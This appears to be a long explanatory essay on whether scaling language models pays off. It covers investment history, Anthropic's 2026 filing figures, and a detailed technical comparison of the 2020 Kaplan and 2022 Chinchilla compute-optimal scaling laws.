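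Sutskever's remark that "you know you'll get something from pre-training" was about the risk that a larger run would not yield a better model. He did not claim that customers would pay enough for that model. He also thought the age of scaling, which he dated to roughly 2020 to 2025, was over. He pointed out that the supply of training text is finite, and he doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. In his view, scaling had drawn so many companies into the same work that there were now more companies than ideas.

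Sutskever had his own reasons to think so, since his company had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, and was betting on research. Those competitors have kept committing money to compute in the year since. But a problem Patel raised in the same conversation applies to much of the newer spending. Pretraining had a clean relation between compute and loss, almost like a law of physics, and he knew of nothing comparable for reinforcement learning. Sutskever said he had the impression, from posts on Twitter, that developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. To the extent that this is true, the first premise covers a shrinking share of what investors are paying for.

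### What the money followed

Altman wrote in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Lockwood, in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*, reads the essay as indirect support for the idea that scaling laws can predict when language models will reach artificial general intelligence. The laws of 2020 and 2022 predict only a model's loss. Altman makes the more modest claim that predictable improvement led to more investment.

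Microsoft announced its first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so the paper cannot have caused that investment. The idea that scaling brings predictable improvement might still have prompted it. Baidu's researchers had already recommended data and computation in 2017 as a lower-risk way to make progress, and OpenAI could have shown Microsoft early results in private.

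The 2019 investment can also be explained without a fitted curve. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February, and anyone could read its output and see that it was better than what came before. In a passage quoted by Contrary Research, Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that a group within OpenAI came to believe "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3" that models would keep improving almost endlessly with more compute. Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 colleagues eventually joined him at Anthropic. Some of these people had also worked on the 2020 law, so nobody can now separate the curve's effect on the group from the effect of watching the models improve.

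Microsoft was also afraid of falling behind. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that the company was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning, and that Google's lead worried him. The email, which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, is much more direct evidence of why Microsoft invested in OpenAI than anything OpenAI's researchers published.

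Spending on compute had been rising for years before the 2020 scaling laws. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade. At the start of that period, a graduate student trained AlexNet, a leading image-recognition system, for a few thousand dollars on one desktop computer with two graphics chips. GPT-3 cost several million dollars by the estimate they cite. Most of the growth in compute came before anyone had fitted a scaling law to large language models. Crediting the law with a separate effect would require evidence that spending rose faster after January 2020 than the earlier trend and the success of GPT-3 would explain.

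About a year after GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea began announcing models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues take this as a sign that there were strong economic incentives to build such models and prestige in announcing them. A very large model can advertise a company's abilities, attract researchers, help to sell unrelated services and serve national pride. Any of these motives would produce the same wave of models, and so would a careful reading of the 2020 scaling law, so the wave doesn't show which of them drove the spending. The announcements did cluster after GPT-3 had shown what a model of that size could do, which suggests that the demonstration mattered.

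The evidence that the law influenced decisions is stronger for laboratories than for investors. OpenAI followed the 2020 analysis when it chose how to train GPT-3, and Anthropic's staff listed the routine decisions for which developers use such fits. This suggests that the law did more to determine the size and shape of training runs than to attract the first large investments. After GPT-3, investors had both the forecast and a working product. Sutskever mentions the two together, and nobody has yet found a way to measure how much money either would have raised alone.

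### Logarithmic returns and rising value

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the main economic objection in *The Scaling Paradox*, which argues that the laws that persuaded people to scale show extremely poor returns to scale. In the 2020 fits, raising compute from 1 to 10 petaflop-days lowers the predicted loss by 0.29 nats, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.26, and the one after that by 0.23. Each increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before, for a slightly smaller gain. With an exponent as small as 0.05, the power law is close to a logarithm over this range, so Altman's first observation describes the loss fairly well.

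Altman's reply is that value can rise faster than loss falls. Suppose that ability I grows with the logarithm of spending C:

I = k × ln C

If value is simply proportional to ability, the objection succeeds. Raising spending from $60 million to $600 million adds exactly as much value as raising it from $6 million to $60 million did, so a company should soon stop. But if value V grows exponentially with ability, the exponential undoes the logarithm:

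V = A × e^(bI) = A × C^(bk)

Value is then a power law in spending with exponent bk. If bk is 1, ten times the spending brings ten times the value. Value grows more slowly than spending if bk is below 1, and faster if it is above 1. "Super-exponential" value would mean that the exponent keeps growing, and in that case there would be no point at which to stop spending. But the scaling law only describes how loss responds to compute, while the factor b, which converts ability into money, depends on customers.

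A company can make money, at least for a while, if its revenue grows as spending raised to an exponent somewhat below 1. Suppose a $60 million training run earns $100 million, a profit of $40 million. A $600 million successor that replaces it must earn $640 million to make the same profit. Revenue must therefore grow 6.4-fold, an exponent of about 0.8, while the model's test loss falls by 11%. If the successor earns less than that, the company would have done better to keep the old model, even if it had forecast the new model's test loss accurately.

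Small improvements might be worth so much partly because errors compound over the steps of a job. A system that gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time finishes the whole job correctly about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, and a customer may be willing to hand the job over. Many customers also want the best model available and will pay little for the second best. This preference can make a lead very profitable for one company without making the industry as a whole any richer.

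The history of OpenAI's models shows that their value has not simply tracked the loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays New York Times estimates that training compute grew about fifty-million-fold from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. If the 2020 law had held throughout, with no floor, the loss would have fallen by about 59%. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2018. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to the accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

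Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports that the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute costs were up 300%. Revenue was nearly 15 times as high and compute costs were four times as high, so the exponent would be about 1.9 if the extra compute had caused all of the extra revenue. It almost certainly did not, because Anthropic was also selling new products, including its coding agent Claude Code, its researchers were finding better methods, and businesses were starting to use AI from every supplier. Some of the revenue probably came at competitors' expense, too. The estimate is good enough to rule out the simplest form of the objection, in which revenue grows only with the logarithm of spending, but it is little help in predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase.

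Altman also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (quoted in Willison, 2025), which counts against the fourth premise. His example is even faster, a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He offered this as good news, because lower prices lead to much more use. But at that rate, a company that has just paid for a training run will see the price of using its model fall by about nine tenths within a year. Customers must then use the model ten times as much to keep revenue level, or the company must earn back the cost quickly and train a better one. Falling prices therefore help to explain why spending continues, but they also shorten the time each run has to pay for itself.

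### Revenue against commitments in 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the fullest public accounts of a company built on this argument. Anthropic filed it on 26 October in preparation for selling shares on Nasdaq. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission against stockholders' financial interests.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The company spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue at the start of 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. That quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters shown. A company that had followed the four premises since 2023 could fairly claim that they had worked so far.

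*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended filing of 2 November, which gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. That was up 47% on the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also emphasizes the slowdown and the higher costs. Anthropic attributes its operating loss of $567 million mainly to two items. It recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations, without which it would have made a profit. It also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than similar compute under long-term ones.

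A company that orders compute years ahead gets a better price than one that waits until it needs the capacity, but it has to pay even if its customers leave. To choose well between the two, the company must predict demand several years out. A scaling law doesn't help with that, however accurately it predicts a model's loss.

Anthropic has chosen to commit early to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Rijo reports that these commitments cover the next two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came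 from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned.

The table compares these sums with Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, which comes to $67.8 billion a year.

| Item | Amount | Years of revenue at the third-quarter rate |
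|---|---|---|
| Contracted future revenue, June | $10.8 billion | 0.2 |
| Cash and short-term investments, June | $131.7 billion | 1.9 |
| Purchase and lease commitments, November | $895.4 billion | 13.2 |
| The same, with the estimated further payments | $1,045–1,070 billion | 15.4–15.8 |

Spread evenly over twenty years, the $895.4 billion would come to about $45 billion a year, or 66 cents for every dollar of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is more than the second quarter's 48 cents but not an impossible burden. The payments will be uneven, though, and Parekh lists about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's AI chips, which alone come to about $32 billion a year. Revenue therefore has to keep growing, as Anthropic tells investors. The company also writes, in a passage Kahn quotes, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

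Rijo gives net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. More than 1,900 of them each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months. This is strong evidence that the models are useful to paying customers, but weaker evidence about the coming years, because very few customers can keep multiplying their spending by nine.

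These figures are not enough to tell whether a particular training run paid for itself. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Most of the revenue came from models it had already trained, while the research money went mainly towards later ones. Suppose a company's first model costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion the following year, while the company spends $5 billion on a second model. It reports a $3 billion loss that year, although the first model earned twice what it cost. If the second model earns only $4 billion the year after and the company stops training, it reports a $4 billion profit, even though that model lost $1 billion. Annual profit is therefore a poor test of the fourth premise while research spending is changing quickly.

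OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a much larger gap, with revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its main investors. Microsoft can therefore earn money from OpenAI's spending even when OpenAI makes large losses, although Microsoft also has to build and run the data centers. Because the fourth premise can hold for a supplier even if it fails for the company that trains the models, a cloud provider's investment doesn't necessarily show that it expects the models to be profitable.

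In a guest column for SiliconANGLE, *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), Jason Bloomberg argues that AI companies may face diseconomies of scale, meaning that each unit of output costs more as the company grows. Selling another copy of a program costs a software company almost nothing, and the large cloud companies lowered their unit costs as they bought more servers, but Bloomberg thinks it is probably wrong to expect the same of AI. Up to June, Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue had fallen by about four fifths in five quarters, which is some evidence against his view. But that ratio can also fall because customers pay more, and the expensive short-term capacity of the third quarter is the kind of rising cost he describes.

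For the industry as a whole, a Brookings Institution paper projects about $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centers and AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032 (Parekh 2026, *'Bigger than a Breadbox' in AI*). That would average 3.6% of the US economy a year, compared with a little over 2% for the railroads in the late nineteenth century. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the projection, warned that the real figure could be substantially lower, and Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at close to 2% of the economy. The Brookings projection works out to about $1.3 trillion a year, or 19 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Many other businesses will use those data centers, but AI customers would have to supply a large part of the return.

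Anthropic's current case to investors is also broader than the one its researchers made in 2022. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who accepts that plan is betting that research will speed up and that Anthropic will win the race, and neither follows from a forecast of the next model's loss.

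## The 2022 finding that model and data should grow equally

The second premise of the investment argument is that a developer knows how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens. This went largely untested for two years after GPT-3, as companies built bigger models and trained them on about as much text as OpenAI had used. In March 2022, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that this was a mistake. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary published in April, called the models of the day "far too large for their compute budget". With the compute it had spent on Gopher, its own largest model, DeepMind could have trained a better model a quarter of the size on four times as much text.

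### The models in question

Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest models that use all of their parameters on every token, and compared them with their own new model, Chinchilla:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
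| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The LaMDA figure is doubtful. In the conference version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues changed it to 768 billion tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion. Even by the highest figure, LaMDA was trained on fewer than six tokens per parameter.

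DeepMind had much more text than it used to train Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, all trained on 300 billion tokens. That was 12.8% of MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news and code that DeepMind had assembled for them.

Hoffmann and colleagues stated the problem formally. A developer usually knows the training compute C in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. The task is to choose N and D so as to

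minimize L(N, D) subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C

where L is the loss at the end of training. Since C is about 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, and the developer has only one free choice. The difficulty is that nobody knows the function L. The researchers estimated it from more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They assumed, as Kaplan and colleagues had, that the best values follow power laws:

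N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

The exponents must add up to about 1 because the product of N and D must grow in proportion to C. The 2020 law put a at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways.

### The best points on many training curves

For their first estimate, the researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, and the longest run used 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. In every run, the learning rate fell tenfold over the planned length.

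They then plotted each run's loss against the compute it had used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and the number of tokens it had processed. They fitted power laws to these points and found that the best model size and number of tokens each grew with compute raised to the power of 0.50. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, they projected that the best model would have 67 billion parameters and be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

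The points with the lowest loss for their compute all came from the last 15% of a training run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling. Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through long runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider one reason the two results differ.

### Curves of equal compute

The second estimate is a more direct answer to the developer's question. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each, they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and gave each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. At 10²¹ FLOPs, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model gets about 167 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model gets about 17 billion tokens.

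The final losses for one compute budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. This is called an IsoFLOP curve. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small to make good use of their data, and models to the right are too large to get enough data within the budget. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, and the projected optimum for Gopher's budget was 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The same method gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 on a collection of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 on a collection of computer code.

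*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says this method has probably become the most widely used of the three, and lists Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. It also shows that the valley is not exactly a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted curve is slightly off unless size and data lower the loss at the same rate. Even with noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published formula, fitting parabolas over a wide range of sizes misplaces the optimum by a few percent, but the exponents are still correct.

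### One formula for the loss

The third estimate fits a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula has the same core as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2019. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, which would remain even if the model were perfectly trained. The third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula with a method that gives little weight to outlying runs, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

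With this formula, a developer can calculate the best division of a budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

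At the optimum, making the model 1% larger gains exactly as much as the resulting 1% cut in data loses. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C / 6)^a and D_opt = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^b

a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β), G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β))

Only α and β determine how fast parameters and tokens should each grow with compute. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger, as it is here, increasing both by the same proportion shrinks the penalty for limited model size faster than the penalty for limited data, so data has to grow faster to keep the two penalties in balance. The fitted values give exponents of a = 0.46 for parameters and b = 0.54 for tokens.

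The table below applies the formula to Gopher's budget, using constants with more decimal places (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found these values in comments in the 2022 paper's source files and reported them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size (nats) | Penalty for data (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.94 |
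| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.92 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 1.92 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.035 | 0.305 | 2.03 |

Limited training data raises the loss of a model of Gopher's size four times as much as limited model size does. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text could lower the loss by only 0.05 nats, while more text could lower it by up to 0.21. For the same training compute, the best size is 40 billion parameters, but a model with 70 billion has a loss only 0.003 nats higher.

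The formula also predicts the return on a bigger budget. If the budget is divided optimally, both penalties shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.155, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Starting from Gopher's budget, that would lower the total loss by only 0.07 nats, or 3.5%. The 2020 law has no irreducible loss and predicts an 11% cut in the total loss for every tenfold increase in compute. An investor who accepts the revision should therefore expect a better model from today's budget but a smaller drop in total loss from increasing it.

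### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but equal growth doesn't determine what that ratio is. The familiar figure of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from where the measured optima fall, as the projections for larger models show. The compute figures are estimated from the training curves.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of Gopher's budget | Tokens, from training curves | Tokens, from IsoFLOP curves | Tokens, from the formula |
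|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1.92 × 10¹⁹ | 1/29,968 | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 1/46 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
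| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

The training curves imply 20 to 22 tokens per parameter at every model size. The IsoFLOP curves imply 20 for a model with a billion parameters and 26.5 for one with a trillion. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

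Under the rule, D is 20N, so C is 120N² and the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget, that gives 69 billion parameters. For GPT-3's, it gives 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

The formula doesn't match the rule, since it implies 27 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and 94 for one with a trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to an error in the original fit and got about 20 when they refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the paper's charts. The paper's model sizes were also ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three ways to count the parameters, with totals that differed by up to 15% for the same model. All three gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

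The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on how much text each token holds. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models with average token lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter at every token length. At that ratio, a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token would need about 13 tokens per parameter, and one that averages 6.16 bytes would need about 10. A developer who changes tokenizer should therefore keep the ratio of bytes to parameters and let the ratio of tokens to parameters change. Parameters and data still grew at nearly the same rate in these experiments, with exponents of about 0.53 and 0.48.

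The projections also made text look like the scarce resource. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 3.7 trillion tokens based on the training curves, and Hoffmann and colleagues give an even higher figure, 4.2 trillion, in the text of their paper. MassiveText contained about 2.35 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters would need nine times as much text as MassiveText, and about 400 times GPT-3's compute. The run would cost about $240 million at the rental price that puts GPT-3's computation at $600,000. Someone with that money could mostly spend it on chips under the 2020 law, but the revision meant they also had to find 21 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that much text to help only if its quality was high.

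### Two tests of the new split

DeepMind first compared the two recommendations at a small compute budget, 10²¹ FLOPs. The best model size for that budget is 4.68 billion parameters according to the 2020 law and 2.86 billion according to the training curves. The researchers trained models with 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, using the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens, finished with a lower loss than the larger one, trained on about 35 billion.

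This result also casts doubt on the explanation Henighan and colleagues offered in 2020, that the advice to favor size might hold at small scales and change later. The recommended model was already too large at 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 12 petaflop-days. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop-days, roughly a thousand times more compute.

But 10²¹ FLOPs lies within the range of budgets the researchers had used for their fits, so the comparison did not test an extrapolation. The recommended model sizes also differed little at that budget. For Gopher's budget, extending the 2020 law from 4.68 billion parameters with its exponent of 0.73 gives about 480 billion parameters, seven times the estimate from the training curves.

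DeepMind tested the revision by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Its three estimates of the best model size for that budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and it chose the top of the range. Chinchilla has 80 layers, as Gopher does, but each layer is half as wide. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.46 × 10²³ training FLOPs for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%, using token counts of 325 billion and 1.34 trillion. With less exact, rounded token counts, the formula 6ND gives a wider gap, 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

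DeepMind compared Chinchilla and Gopher on 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on all of them. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher. On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. A group of competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

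The size of the improvement varied on other tests:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, five examples given) | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions (search queries, five examples given) | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors, no examples given) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
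| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The gains were large on reading comprehension and on trivia and search questions, which the models had to answer from memory. They were small or absent on two of the common-sense tests. Megatron-Turing NLG, with more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla, scored slightly below it on LAMBADA and HellaSwag and slightly above it on PIQA. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of Gopher's computation and memory to run.

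The comparison does not test the split alone, because DeepMind had also improved its training methods before it trained Chinchilla. It used a newer version of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. When the researchers tried both set-ups on a model with 680 million parameters, the one used for Chinchilla was clearly better, so some of Chinchilla's advantage must come from these changes. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have contained more of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the perplexity results than on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests.

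The two tests offset some of each other's weaknesses. The small one held the other settings fixed, and the large one extended the result to a budget nearly 200 times that of the largest trial. Together they are strong evidence that Gopher was much too large. They do not show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, because DeepMind trained no model with 40 or 100 billion parameters on the same budget.

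### Limits of the evidence

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. Nearly all their evidence also came from runs that used each piece of text at most once, so it is of little help to a developer who runs out of new text and has to repeat some.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports that its power law did not fit perfectly. Lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest compute budgets had different slopes. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at the largest of these budgets, so the paper warns that it might still overestimate the best size for very large budgets.

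Later work has not confirmed the direction of that bend. *Skaling* (2026) analyzes the newer Farseer training runs and finds that the best number of tokens per parameter falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as C^−0.14, so model size would grow as about C^0.57 and data as C^0.43. Estimates far beyond the data depend heavily on the formula. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in the data, DeepMind's formula fitted to these runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other estimates fall between 20 and 40. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that growth as the square root of compute fits both the Chinchilla and the Farseer runs well. All these exponents for model size are much closer to 0.5 than to 0.73, so the later evidence supports roughly equal growth. It gives less support to any exact ratio of tokens to parameters for runs far larger than those already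 completed.

### What was overturned and what survived

The 2022 revision changed the recommended split of compute between model size and training data, and it undercut the practice of training every large model on about 300 billion tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. The 2020 law recommended a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text.

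The 2020 claim that loss falls predictably with scale still held, and DeepMind relied on it to choose Chinchilla's size from much smaller runs. GPT-3's loss had stayed close to the 2020 trend even though OpenAI had divided its compute budget poorly between model size and data.

The 2022 revision also kept the advice to stop training well before the loss levels off. In the 2020 recipe, the best run ends with a loss about 10% above the level its model could eventually reach. By DeepMind's formula, Chinchilla ended about 8% above its own limit. The two studies agree that training a model to its limit wastes compute, but they differ on how large the model should be for a given compute budget.

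More compute can also make up for a poor split between parameters and data. Shortly after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens with roughly five times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens for PaLM's compute, but PaLM still beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.90 nats for a model like PaLM trained on DeepMind's text, compared with 1.92 for Chinchilla.

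## Why the two studies disagreed and how far such fits can be trusted

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would build a model 155 times larger under the 2020 law and 32 times larger under the 2022 revision. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested one reason for the difference, but two other groups tested it in 2024 and found better explanations.

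Those groups had a larger gap to explain than the headline figures suggest. The 2020 runs all used one batch size and gave an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the losses of short runs from measurements partway through long ones, while the learning rate was still high. A run planned for the shorter length would have ended with a low learning rate and a lower loss, so the 2020 method overestimated the loss of short runs.

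A mismatched learning-rate schedule does raise the loss, but it may not change the recommended split of compute between model size and data. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, point out that DeepMind showed only that the mismatch raises the loss. If it raises the loss of every short run by about the same amount, the curve of loss against model size moves up, but its lowest point stays at the same size. The schedule can change the recommended split only if it raises the loss more for some model sizes than for others.

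Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this on models with fewer than 5 million parameters. When they trained each model once with a shrinking learning rate, as in 2020, they got an exponent of 0.46. When they trained each model at six different lengths and matched the schedule to each length, as DeepMind had done, they got 0.49. If the schedule had caused the disagreement, the 2020 method should have given the higher exponent.

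Porian and colleagues reached the same conclusion with models up to nearly 200 times larger. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run moved their exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they later got 0.50 with a learning rate that never shrank after its initial rise. The matched schedules did lower the loss substantially in both large and small runs. DeepMind was right that the 2020 schedule made short runs look worse, but the schedule explains very little of the disagreement.

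### Embedding parameters and small models

Pearce and Song blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The 2020 study left out the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is as long as the network is wide. If researchers make a network deeper in proportion to its width, the rest of its parameters grow with the cube of the width, while the table grows only with the width itself. The table therefore makes up most of a very small model and almost none of a large one. From the sizes of DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song estimated

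total parameters = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

where M is the number of parameters outside the table. When M grows a hundredfold, from 1 million to 100 million, the total grows only 21-fold, from 5.7 million to 122 million. A researcher who counts only M will therefore see model size rise too steeply.

Leaving out the table also makes small models look more compute-efficient than they are. The omission excludes 83% of the compute when M is 1 million, but only 18% when M is 100 million. The best model size therefore seems too small at low compute budgets, and must grow faster with budget to reach the right value at high ones.

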